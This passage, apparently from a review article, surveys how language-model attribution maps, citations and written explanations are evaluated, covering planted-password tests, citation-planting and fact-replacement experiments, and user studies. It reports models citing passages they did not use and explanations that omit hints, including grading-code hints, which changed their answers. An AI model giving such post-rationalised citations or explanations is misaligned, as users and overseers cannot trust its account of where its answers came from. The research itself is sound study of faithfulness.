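Unlike most methods, ABO finds the tokens that would make the answer more likely if the model paid more attention to them, whether or not the model relied on them. With a hidden password, these are also the tokens the model relied on, but the two sets may differ when a prompt repeats a fact. In the museum example, extra attention to sentence A alone could raise the answer's probability enough, and the penalty would then make ABO less likely to highlight B as well.

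ABO is slower than AT2 because its search takes 50 to 200 steps for each prompt, while AT2 needs no search once it is trained. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ABO's results can vary from run to run.

Attention biases can change what a model writes. In one school mathematics problem, a model calculated 25% of all 20 students in a dance class instead of 25% of those remaining after some had enrolled in another style. Adding a bias to the word "remaining" corrected the answer. Zhang and colleagues fixed 45 of 50 such mistakes this way, which supports the idea behind ABO. But they chose the misread words by hand, so the experiment did not test ABO's maps.

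### Shares and rankings

A map can have a very low Hit Ratio and still show the right words clearly. Suppose 100 relevant tokens share 10% of the total score, and 9,900 irrelevant ones share the other 90%. Each relevant token gets 0.1% on average and each irrelevant one about 0.009%, so the relevant tokens are 11 times darker. The Hit Ratio is still only 10%, because the thousands of tiny scores on irrelevant tokens add up. Attention methods produce many such scores because the softmax never gives a token exactly zero.

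The same calculation can be done for the reported results. This table shows how many times higher the average relevant token scored than the average irrelevant one on Mistral:

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Gradient times input | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| TokenSHAP | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| TDD | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| AtMan | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| AT2 | 3.3 | 8.2 |
| Attention bias optimisation | 10.7 | 25.2 |

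By this measure, every method separates the relevant text better in the longer prompt, the opposite of what the Hit Ratio suggests. The results on Llama 2 are mixed. AT2's ratio rises from 3.3 at 1,000 tokens to 5.7 at 2,000, then falls to 3.7 at 4,000. Gradient times input ends up slightly below 1, worse than chance.

A high ratio doesn't guarantee that the darkest words are the right ones. In the 10,000-token prompt, about 72 tokens are relevant and 9,928 are not. If 1% of the irrelevant tokens scored higher than the password, a reader would see 99 of them before reaching it. The Hit Ratio can also be too high, since a map that coloured only the question at the end would get 100% without highlighting the password.

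A reader who notices only the darkest words is relying on how the tokens rank. Zhang and colleagues don't report where the password ranked, but they tested rankings on ordinary questions about long texts. They removed the lowest-scoring tokens and measured how often the model still answered correctly. With half the tokens removed, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 79.6% of the questions correctly using gradient-norm scores, 81.7% using ABO, and 45.5% when every token had the same score. With 90% removed, the figures were 41.0%, 65.1% and 3.6%. So even the gradient norm, whose Hit Ratio is close to chance, ranked many useful tokens near the top. However, this is a deletion test, and nobody knows exactly which tokens the model needed.

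More recent experiments measure rankings on planted text directly. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, used the tests that Pan and colleagues had released with FlashTrace, in which a model looks up facts planted among distractors. They measured how many of the tokens in the planted sentences ranked in the top tenth, where a random ranking would find about 10%. These are some of the results, in percent, for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model:

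| Method | 2 facts | 4 facts | 8 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering tokens and measuring the effect | 39.1 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| FlashTrace | 46.3 | 39.6 | 7.7 |
| DeltaTrace | 67.2 | 47.2 | 13.6 |

With two planted facts, the darkest tenth of the best map contained about two thirds of the right tokens. With eight, it contained little more than a random map would. The fixed limit may explain part of that drop, because the top tenth can't hold all the planted sentences if they make up more than a tenth of the text. But some methods did worse than chance, which the limit can't explain.

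Liang and colleagues' method, DeltaTrace, compares two runs of the model, one on the real prompt and one with the tokens under study replaced by a neutral marker. It then works backwards through the network like an ordinary gradient, but uses the slope of a straight line between the two runs instead of the slope at one point. It gives the full score of 1 for the one-input network whose gradient is zero at x = 2, as integrated gradients does. The scores always add up to the measured change, and negative scores mark words that made the answer less likely.

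Liang and colleagues' results also show that deletion tests and planted-fact tests can rank methods differently. On a newer Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, DeltaTrace found more of the planted tokens than FlashTrace in all three tests that asked for several facts, but FlashTrace did better in all three on RISE, a deletion measure. The comparison is rough because FlashTrace traced the answer back through the reasoning three times for the planted-token results and only once for the RISE results.

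Highlighting whole passages may be easier. Wang and colleagues planted one or three statements in a text of length 10,000 and had TracLLM pick five passages of 100 words each. They report that it found the statements effectively. A highlighted 100-word passage that contains the answer is more useful to a reader than a few highlighted words scattered over twenty pages.

### Facts that the model already knows

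A hidden password tests maps under favourable conditions, because the model can get the answer from only one place. Trinh and colleagues studied what happens when the model has also learned the facts in its context. They built WMDP-Cyber++, a dataset of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about computer security, each with six passages. Three passages come from a collection the researchers used to fine-tune the model (train it further), and three from a collection they kept out of this training. GPT-4o chose passages relevant to the question and joined them into a single document.

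Fine-tuning raised the share of questions that Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters answered correctly without any passages from 42.2% to 76.6%. For a Qwen 3 model of the same size, the share rose from 53.8% to 96.8%. Trinh and colleagues used ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley to rank the six passages for each model, before and after the training. TokenShapley, which is a different method from TokenSHAP, compares the model's internal representations of the answer and the context.

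To compare two rankings, they used rank-biased overlap, which gives most weight to the top of the list:

agreement = Σ 0.5ᵈ × (share of the top d passages that both rankings have in common)

The sum starts at d = 1, so agreement on the top passage accounts for half of the score. Identical rankings score 1. The methods scored between 0.34 and 0.56 across three models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. This is weak agreement, since two random orders of six passages would average about 0.33. But the measure is strict, because swapping only the first two passages lowers a perfect score to 0.5.

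Trinh and colleagues argue that a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whether or not the model has learned the same fact. This is reasonable if a score is meant to measure the role of the knowledge in the passage, but a score that measures the text's effect on a particular model should change when the model changes. A passage that was essential before training may be unnecessary afterwards, so a faithful contributive map would rank it lower. Fine-tuning may also change a model in other ways, and ContextCite's scores vary somewhat because its deletions are random. To find out how much of the disagreement comes from the learned facts, researchers could fine-tune the same model on unrelated texts and compare the results.

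ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM all measure changes in the probability of the answer, and their scores tended to be lower after fine-tuning, as one would expect. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly.

Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores can identify which passages the model had learned from. They gave each method a rule that labels low-scoring passages as already known and high-scoring ones as new. Half of the passages were known and half were new, so guessing would get 50% right. Every method stayed close to that, and the best reached 52%. On the two 8-billion-parameter models, no other cut-off worked noticeably better, so the choice of cut-off doesn't explain the poor results.

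The choice of questions makes this result less surprising. The test included only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without any passages and the original model could not. If a model can answer without any of the six passages, removing one may change little, whether or not that passage was in its training data. The scores would then be almost useless for telling the two kinds of passage apart.

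### What a low score can mean

In the pandas example, suppose one model has never learned that df.append() works in version 1.x. It gives the answer a probability of 0.95 with the documentation passage and 0.10 without it, so leave-one-out gives the passage a score of 2.25. A second model knows the fact from training and gives the answer a probability of 0.95 with the passage and 0.93 without it, so the passage scores 0.02, about what an irrelevant passage would get. A user would see very different scores even though the prompt, the answer and the support that the passage provides are the same in both cases.

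A program that discards low-scoring passages could therefore remove the documentation a user needs to check the answer. Trinh and colleagues raise a similar concern about SelfCite's training reward, which is based on removal effects. Under such a reward, the model earns little for citing a passage that confirms what it would write without it.

Running the model once more with no context can partly resolve the ambiguity. If it gives the same answer, it may have learned the fact in training, so a low score isn't evidence that a passage is irrelevant. If the answer becomes much less likely, it depended on something in the context, and a low-scoring passage is either irrelevant or repeats information found elsewhere, as in the museum example. Removing groups of passages can then help distinguish these two cases.

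A model's internal state may also show where an answer came from. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a small classifier (a probe) to predict from that state whether a model had taken a name from its context or recalled it from training. They first tested which names the model could recall without help. They then removed every mention of those names from the text, so that the model had to recall them, and left the other names in. The probes reached an F1 score of up to 0.96 on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

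Classifiers that saw only the text scored 0.65 to 0.67, so wording explains some of the probes' success but far from all of it. It is less clear what the probes detect, because in these examples the model took a name from the context exactly when the context contained it. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting whether the prompt contained the answer. Brink and colleagues also report good results when the context contradicts what the model has learned. But in the pandas example the two agree, so either could have produced the answer. A probe also gives a single result for the whole answer and doesn't show which passage the model used.

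### Ordinary prompts and current models

Unlike most of what people ask about, a hidden password appears once, is unrelated to the text around it or to anything the model has learned, and can be copied in a single word. In a set of search results, most pages discuss the same topic, several may state the same fact, and the model may already know it. A method that can't find a hidden password will probably struggle with search results too, but one that finds it may still fail on them, especially if it works by removing one passage at a time.

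Longer answers are also harder to map. When the password had several tokens, AT2's Hit Ratio on the 10,000-token prompts fell from 5.6% to 3.2% on Mistral, and ABO's from 15.4% to 13.2%. When models write out their reasoning, most of the credit for an answer goes to the reasoning and little reaches the prompt, as Pan and colleagues measured. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test mainly covers looking up a fact, and say researchers should extend it to reasoning and dialogue.

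The models in these experiments are small and open, because the researchers needed access to their internals or had to train them further. Today's leading commercial models are much more capable and have probably learned more of the facts in ordinary documents, so knowledge stored in their weights should hide the role of a passage more often than it does in an 8-billion-parameter model. The experiments' exact numbers are less likely to apply to these models. In Bastings and colleagues' tests, the best method for one type of network was among the worst for another, and some current models, including the newer Qwen model in Liang and colleagues' experiments, partly replace attention with a different kind of memory.

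Developers can run a small version of the password test on their own model and prompts. They can add a made-up fact to a typical document, ask about it, and see whether their tool ranks that sentence first. Moving the sentence around the document would show whether position matters, and adding a second copy would show whether the tool handles repetition. To test the effect of knowledge stored in the model's weights, they could replace the made-up fact with one that the model states correctly without any context.

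## Tests of whether models use the passages they cite

Copilot and many other AI products show numbered citations instead of heat maps. A reader can open a cited passage and check whether it supports the sentence, but it takes an experiment to find out whether the model used the passage, because the answer and the citation look the same either way.

### How citations are made

Some systems add citations after the model finishes its answer, by searching for passages that match each sentence. In a paper on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call such citations unfaithful by design, because the matching step uses no information about how the model reached its answer. The links in Traceable Text have the same limit, because GPT-4 makes them after writing the summary.

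Other systems give the model numbered passages and tell it to cite them as it writes. The passages are in the context, so they can shape the answer. But the model usually writes each statement before its citation, and nothing forces it to cite the passage it used.

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, train a model with a reward for citing passages that affect its answer. If r is a statement, C the full context and E the cited sentences, the reward adds two measurements:

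drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

These are close to the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of DeYoung and colleagues, on a log scale. The term log p(r | C) cancels, which leaves

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

In the museum example, where sentences A and B both give the opening year and C is about the café, the possible citations earn:

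| Cited sentences | Probability with only these | Probability without these | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| A, B and C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | −2.2 |

The reward is higher when a model cites every copy of a fact, whereas leave-one-out would miss them. But adding an unneeded sentence, such as the café sentence, doesn't lower the reward, so a model can learn to cite too much. Chuang and colleagues found that training without a correction raised the average citation length from 84 to 153 tokens and lowered precision on Hotpot QA from 78% to 63%. They fixed this by padding the shorter citations in the training data with random nearby sentences, so that the model no longer learned to prefer citations just for being longer.

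The reward is also a weak test of a citation when the model can answer correctly without the passage, as in the pandas example, because citing the right passage then earns only slightly more than citing an irrelevant one.

Chuang and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model write ten candidate citations for each statement and kept the one with the highest reward. They then trained the model to prefer these citations to its original ones. This raised its citation F1 score on LongBench-Cite, a set of questions about long documents, from 73.8 to 77.9. The score rose to 79.1 when the trained model also chose among ten candidates.

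GPT-4o awarded those scores by judging whether the cited sentences supported each statement. Rewarding a model for finding causes therefore improved support, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether the citations point to causes. ContextCite, which estimates causes directly, scored only 68.9. Chuang and colleagues attribute this to ContextCite having to estimate every sentence's importance from scratch. Some of the sentences it found may also have affected the answer without supporting it, and the benchmark counts those as errors.

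Only the last of these approaches measures how cited passages affect the answer, and it does so only during training, when the software computes the reward. The trained model writes citations without this check, so a single citation is at best a good guess about which passage affected the answer.

### Correct citations and faithful ones

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement.

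In one example, a user asks for the capital of Germany and the model answers "Berlin." One document in its context states that Berlin is the capital, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. The model may have read the answer in the first document, and then citing it is faithful. But the model may instead have answered from knowledge stored in its weights and then looked for a document that agreed. In that case, citing the first document is correct but not faithful, because the model didn't use it to produce the answer. The reader sees the same text either way. If the model cites the nightlife document because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is neither correct nor faithful.

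A citation is faithful in this sense only if it makes both a corroborative and a contributive claim and both are true. By this definition, citing the line that misled the model about the bridge would be unfaithful, even though that line caused the mistake.

Wallat and colleagues derive two tests from the definition. If someone changes the relevant fact in a cited document, the model should either change its statement or get the answer from somewhere else. If someone adds irrelevant text to the context and the answer stays the same, the citation should not change.

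### Planting the answer's words elsewhere

Wallat and colleagues ran the second test on Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. Command-R+ marks the exact words that each citation covers, usually two to four tokens, such as "Emperor penguin". They had it answer questions from Natural Questions using five passages each, then copied the marked words to the end of a different document and ran the model again. The words "Emperor penguin" alone are not evidence for any claim, so if the model now cites the altered document for them, it is probably matching text.

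Command-R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random one, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. These percentages cover only the new answers that contained the same words again, which were 63% to 70% of all new answers.

Wallat and colleagues' summary that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness goes too far, because they measured that rate on documents they had altered to attract a citation. They also didn't report how often the model would have cited the same documents without the planted words.

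Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with that comparison added:

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites it | no words planted)

Khan and Bhuyan tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model trained to follow instructions, and three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning. The prompt required exactly one citation per sentence. From each sentence, they planted the four consecutive words with the most letters, and they counted a citation only if the model attached it to the matching sentence in its new answer.

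In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

The comparison matters more for some documents than for others. If the model retrieved a passage but didn't cite it, removing the planted words restores the original prompt. Because the software always picked the most likely token, the model would write its original answer again, so the control rate is zero. For passages from unrelated questions, the control rate was 0.2%.

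For passages that the model had already cited for another sentence, the result depends heavily on what counts as a citation. If any citation of the passage counts, the model cited the altered passage 79% to 90% of the time. This is below the control rate, which is 100% because Khan and Bhuyan selected passages that the model already cited. If only a citation for the matching sentence counts, the attributable rate is 11% to 20%.

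These are the main results, in percent, for passages that the model had retrieved but not cited:

| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that about one citation in seven is unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions. That rate fits two of the three Wikipedia datasets, but on QAMPARI the original model's rate is closer to one in eleven.

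Training the agents mainly to give correct final answers didn't make their citations more faithful. This is unsurprising, since an agent that answers correctly but cites the wrong passage still gets its full reward. No agent's citations were significantly more faithful than the original model's on any dataset, and the experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a difference of seven percentage points. R-Search was slightly worse than the original model on all four datasets, though the difference was statistically significant only on web pages.

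Khan and Bhuyan turned off the agents' own searching and gave every model the same five passages. This kept the evidence equal, but it weakens the comparison because the agents had learned to work in a different format. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model. The agents might cite differently when they search for themselves.

The models may also have followed the planted words because the prompt told them to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage does contain words from the answer. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but haven't checked by hand how often it applies.

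More importantly, neither experiment shows where the answer came from. The model may well have taken Ledger's name from the article about him and then chosen a citation by matching words. A citation that does not change may also be post-rationalised. The one-in-seven figure therefore measures how often planted words can change a citation. The share of unfaithful citations in ordinary answers could be higher or lower.

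### Changing the fact in the passages

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran a version of the first test. They took a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model gives the false number, it used the passages, and if it repeats the original, it relied on knowledge stored in its weights.

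In one example, researchers changed the passages about the Seljuk Empire to give the year 1866, but the model still wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited two of those passages. When they changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967, however, the model reported 1967.

They tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model on questions from ASQA, a dataset of questions that need a longer answer:

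| Model | Claims from memory | Of these, share with a citation | Share of claims from passages with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

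The four larger models cited passages about as readily when they answered from memory as when they answered from the passages, so a citation doesn't show that the model got the fact from the passage. The rate tends to rise with size within the Qwen family, perhaps because larger models know more. Nobody has run this test on the leading commercial models, so it's unclear whether the trend continues.

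The rates depend a lot on the details of the test. In an earlier version, Abbas and colleagues forgot to change the passages' titles, so a model could still read the true year there. Fixing this cut the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 18.7% to 8.2%. For the same model, the rate also rose as they moved the year further, from 4.6% for 2 to 5 years to 8.2% for 18 to 40 years and 16.3% for 120 to 200 years.

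Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, and a model that does so may still have relied on the original passage, so the smallest changes are the fairest test. In about a quarter of its answers, the largest Qwen model gave the false number but added that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these as answers from the passages, and without them the model's rate would be 20.0% instead of 13.3%.

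Abbas and colleagues then looked for a way to identify claims from memory that took fewer resources. They scored each method by how often it rated a claim from memory as more suspicious than a claim from the passages, so guessing scores 0.5. Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim averaged 0.51. They explain that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so checking for support can't reveal that the claim came from memory.

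That is a good argument about ordinary citations, but it doesn't explain this result. The researchers had changed every passage, so none agreed with the claims from memory. For the 7-billion-parameter model, none of the 35 claims from memory cited a passage containing the claim's number, while 96.5% of the cited claims from the passages did. A simple search for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The poor score mostly shows that the checking software often misses a wrong date.

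ContextCite did no better, scoring 0.507 on the same model, because removing a passage may change little even when the model used it. The best method compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages. It averaged 0.79, but at most 45% of the claims it flagged came from memory.

This method mainly detects whether the model can produce a claim without the passages, rather than whether it used them. For 220 claims, the 7-billion-parameter model could produce the right number without any passages, but it still followed the changed passages in 191 of those cases. Trinh and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to use attribution scores to identify passages that a model had learned from.

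For a developer, the replacement test is more useful than any of these detectors. It takes one extra answer from the model per claim and doesn't require access to the model's internals. But it needs a fact that someone can change cleanly, which is rarer in long explanations. About 17% of the answers to ELI5, a set of questions that ask for explanations, contained a suitable number, compared with about 70% for ASQA.

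### The parts of a model that produce a citation

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to see what makes it add a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated document of the same form. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it had used it.

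Their method, activation patching, copies the result of one internal component from one run into the other and measures what changes. Here they measured whether the model preferred to follow its answer with an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or with a full stop. If d is the model's score for the bracket minus its score for the full stop, then

effect = (d after patching − d with the unrelated document) / (d with the relevant document − d with the unrelated document)

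Suppose d is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the unrelated one, a difference of 6. If copying one component from the first run into the second raises d to 1, an increase of 3, the effect is 3/6, so that component restores half of the preference for citing.

van Dort and Heuss found that many components contribute, in roughly three stages. Early in the network, the model registers that "Uganda" appears in both the document and the question. Attention heads and other components in layers 10 to 20 then pass this on. Disrupting a single head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but no single component could restore most of it. Later components, including a head in layer 24, combine the signals and favour the bracket over the full stop.

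Strengthening or weakening these components confirmed that they affect citation. Multiplying the output of the most helpful components by 1.2 made the model add more than 90% of the citations it had wrongly left out, with almost no effect on its answers. Weakening the components that citation depended on removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations.

On Hotpot QA, where the model has to cite several documents, strengthening the same components raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

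The model's internal state at the answer word was not among the strongest influences on the citation. Van Dort and Heuss take this to mean that the citation may come from a shallow process that runs alongside the model's work on the answer. This would help explain the results of the planting experiments. A passage on the right topic already shares names with the question, so adding a few words from the answer might be enough to make the model cite it. Command-R+ did cite altered passages far more often when they were relevant than when they were random.

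But the experiment can't establish that the two processes are separate, because van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produces the answer. Their choice of documents also made name matching easy to find, since the relevant document mentioned Uganda and the unrelated one didn't, so the name was enough to tell them apart. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would better test whether the model checks for anything more. The context held only one document, so the model had to decide whether to cite it, whereas the planting experiments test which passage a model cites. The study offers a plausible mechanism for post-rationalisation in one model but doesn't show how often it happens.

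*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful about extending the finding to other models. It studied longer reports, drawing on up to 15 documents, by two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. A still larger model judged that the cited document didn't support the text in 93 of the 3-billion-parameter model's 301 citations and 107 of the 8-billion-parameter model's 572.

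Correct citations tended to come with more activity in the feed-forward blocks, which store much of the knowledge held in the network's weights. In the smaller model, the feed-forward blocks and the attention heads also pushed in similar directions for correct citations, while in the larger model they contributed different information.

Dassen and colleagues suggest that the model uses its knowledge to confirm what it reads. But their labels record only whether a citation is correct. A model that answers from memory and then finds a passage that agrees would also produce correct citations and show a strong contribution from memory, so the results fit this kind of post-rationalisation just as well.

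### Steering written explanations with a heat map

A citation is a very short explanation of an answer, and users can also ask a model to explain its answer in words. *Faithfulness Serum* (Alon, Zimerman and Wolf, 2026) tested whether such explanations mention the evidence that changed the model's answer.

In one test, researchers gave a model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer. They then asked again with a hint added, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is C," and finally asked the model for its reasons. If the model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had evidently caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

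The models often did not mention the hint. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters acknowledged using a professor's opinion in 36% of cases, but a hint hidden in code in only 3%. Of two older commercial models, Gemini 2.0 Flash never mentioned a hint hidden in markup, and GPT-4o mentioned one in at most 12% of cases. In a separate test, Llama acknowledged a Stanford professor's hint 21% of the time and a taxi driver's 2%, although both had changed its answer.

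Alon and colleagues then used a heat map to improve the explanations. They computed it with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the score of an output among the parts of the network that produced it and works backwards to the input tokens. While the model wrote its explanation, they increased its attention to each token of the question in proportion to that token's score:

new attention = old attention + α × attribution score

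They made this change in layers 17 to 19 and chose the largest α that didn't make the text repetitive. These are the shares of explanations that credited the hint, in percent, as judged by another language model:

| Type of hint | Llama 3.1, normal | Llama 3.1, steered | Qwen 2.5, normal | Qwen 2.5, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer obtained without permission | 8.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 29.6 |
| Answer hidden in markup | 3.0 | 10.0 | 11.6 | 22.3 |
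| Someone's opinion | 36.1 | 47.7 | 66.3 | 69.1 |
| Answer hidden in grading code | 2.8 | 10.7 | 14.4 | 17.3 |

Steering helped in every case, but for most types of hint the explanations still usually left it out.

Alon and colleagues' method risks being circular because it treats the heat map as a guide to the evidence the model used, and then makes the explanation agree with the map. If the map highlights the wrong words, the steered explanation may give those words as the reason, and the agreement between the two would seem to confirm both. A reader would probably find the mistake harder to spot in fluent prose than in the heat map.

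The hints provide a partial check, because Alon and colleagues can tell from the changed answers, without relying on the map, that the hint mattered. The quality of the map also seems to matter, since steering with attention rollout helped less. But the main test includes only questions where the hint changed the answer, so it can't show whether steering also makes a model credit hints that had no effect. Researchers could test this by adding hints that the model ignores, or that agree with its original answer, and counting how often the steered explanation gives them as the reason.

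## Experiments with readers and observations of real use

A link from an answer to a source can help a reader catch a mistake even if the model never used that source. This depends on what the reader does with the link, and experiments have had very different results. In one, links helped people notice errors they would otherwise have missed. In another, highlights made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

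### Finding mistakes in medical summaries

The best result so far comes from Traceable Text, which links the claims in an AI-written summary to passages in a medical note. Kambhamettu and colleagues recruited 21 people, mostly from a university's advisory council of patients and families, and analysed the answers of the 20 who finished. Each person answered eight questions, each about a different note. They had the links for half of the questions and only the summary and the note for the rest. Four of the summaries contained real mistakes by GPT-4. Doctors had verified the other four, along with their links.

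Each question had five options, and participants had to select all the correct ones and no others, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time.

| | With links | Without links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, summary with mistakes | 70% | 12.5% |
| Correct answers, verified summary | 90% | 75% |
| Average time, summary with mistakes | 1.8 minutes | 2.9 minutes |

In the first row, 28 out of 40 answers were correct against 5 out of 40, a difference far too large to be chance. In the second, the counts were 36 and 30, which is not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.08). People without links got seven out of eight answers wrong when the summary contained mistakes, yet they were not significantly less confident than people with links.

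The experiment probably overstates the benefit in everyday reading. Kambhamettu and colleagues wrote questions that participants could answer only by noticing a disagreement between the summary and the note, so participants had a hint about where to look that a patient reading at home doesn't get. Mistakes are also rarer in practice. When doctors reviewed 34 of GPT-4's summaries, they reported fabrications in three and extrapolations (claims that go beyond the note without contradicting it) in three.

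In the last part of each session, participants read one of their own medical notes. Six started with the summary and used the links to look up details, and three of these followed every link. Five who were more comfortable with medical notes started with the note and used the links to understand difficult passages. One person found an error in the note. All 20 said they would use the interface again.

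Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that readers who can jump straight to a linked passage may never read the whole note, and that a link to an unrelated passage could make a false claim look supported.

### Highlights that make wrong answers convincing

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, tested a simpler kind of link called highlighted chain of thought. The model first repeats the question with tags around the facts it selects as important. It then writes its reasoning and puts a matching tag on each phrase that uses one of those facts, and the interface shows matching tags in the same colour. The model chooses the tags itself, and nothing in the process measures whether a highlighted fact affected the answer.

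The researchers asked 63 students to judge whether a model's answers were right. Each student saw ten answers to school mathematics problems or questions about a reading passage, and had at most two minutes for each. The answers came from a pool of 120, half of which were wrong. The researchers randomly assigned each student to see the answers either with coloured highlights or with the highlighting tags removed, so only the colours differed.

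| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Correct judgements when the model was right | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Correct judgements when the model was wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

The highlights saved students a quarter of the time, but students who had them accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for those who didn't. Students with highlights also accepted more of the right answers, so the higher score in the second row may only mean that highlights made them more likely to accept any answer. If the two groups were about equal in size, then given the spread between students, chance could easily explain the six-point gain on right answers, though it is much harder for chance to explain the 17-point loss on wrong ones.

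Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights should still improve accuracy overall, because models are usually right. By their figures, this holds if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If 900 of a model's 1,000 answers were right, students would judge about 815 correctly with highlights and 782 without. But they would accept 45 of the 100 wrong answers instead of 28. Whether the overall gain justifies accepting more wrong answers depends on how much harm a mistake would do. It would not for a medical dose or a legal deadline.

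Asking for the tags also improved the models' accuracy by two to three percentage points over ordinary step-by-step reasoning on most kinds of task, so readers would see fewer wrong answers.

As in the snack-booth example, highlighting the right numbers doesn't show that the model used them correctly. A student in a hurry may think matching colours mean someone has checked the calculation, which would explain the false confidence.

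### Explanations, sources and clicks

The largest of these experiments tests written explanations and links to outside sources separately. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 American adults answer eight difficult yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from "Theta", an invented AI system. Theta answered four of the questions correctly and four incorrectly. Each answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both. Every participant saw each of these formats once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The researchers had registered their plan in advance.

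This table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta:

| What came with the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people follow Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, as a good link should. Still, people with sources alone accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers. This was partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, and participants found the wrong answers more plausible even without explanations or sources.

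Sources alone gave the best overall accuracy, but only because Theta was wrong half the time. With a system that was right nine times out of ten, giving both would do better on the same figures, with about 74% of final answers correct against 69% for sources alone. When Theta was wrong, sources reduced the number of people misled but raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale.

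Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and 45 clicked on at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them and about 20% when there were no sources. Some of that difference may exist because people who click on sources differ from those who don't. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but almost two thirds of those who opened one still gave the wrong answer.

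Some explanations contradicted themselves. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it didn't. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting such contradictions, which would direct readers' attention to the weakest part of an answer rather than to its support.

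Before the main experiment, the researchers watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine took at least some of its answers as descriptions of how it had reached them. Two of the nine got that impression from the citations. One of these two, who knew a lot about language models, said a citation implies "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source". The tests of citations showed this contributive claim to be unreliable, but readers can infer it even when an interface offers citations only as support.

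### Less trust but no more editing

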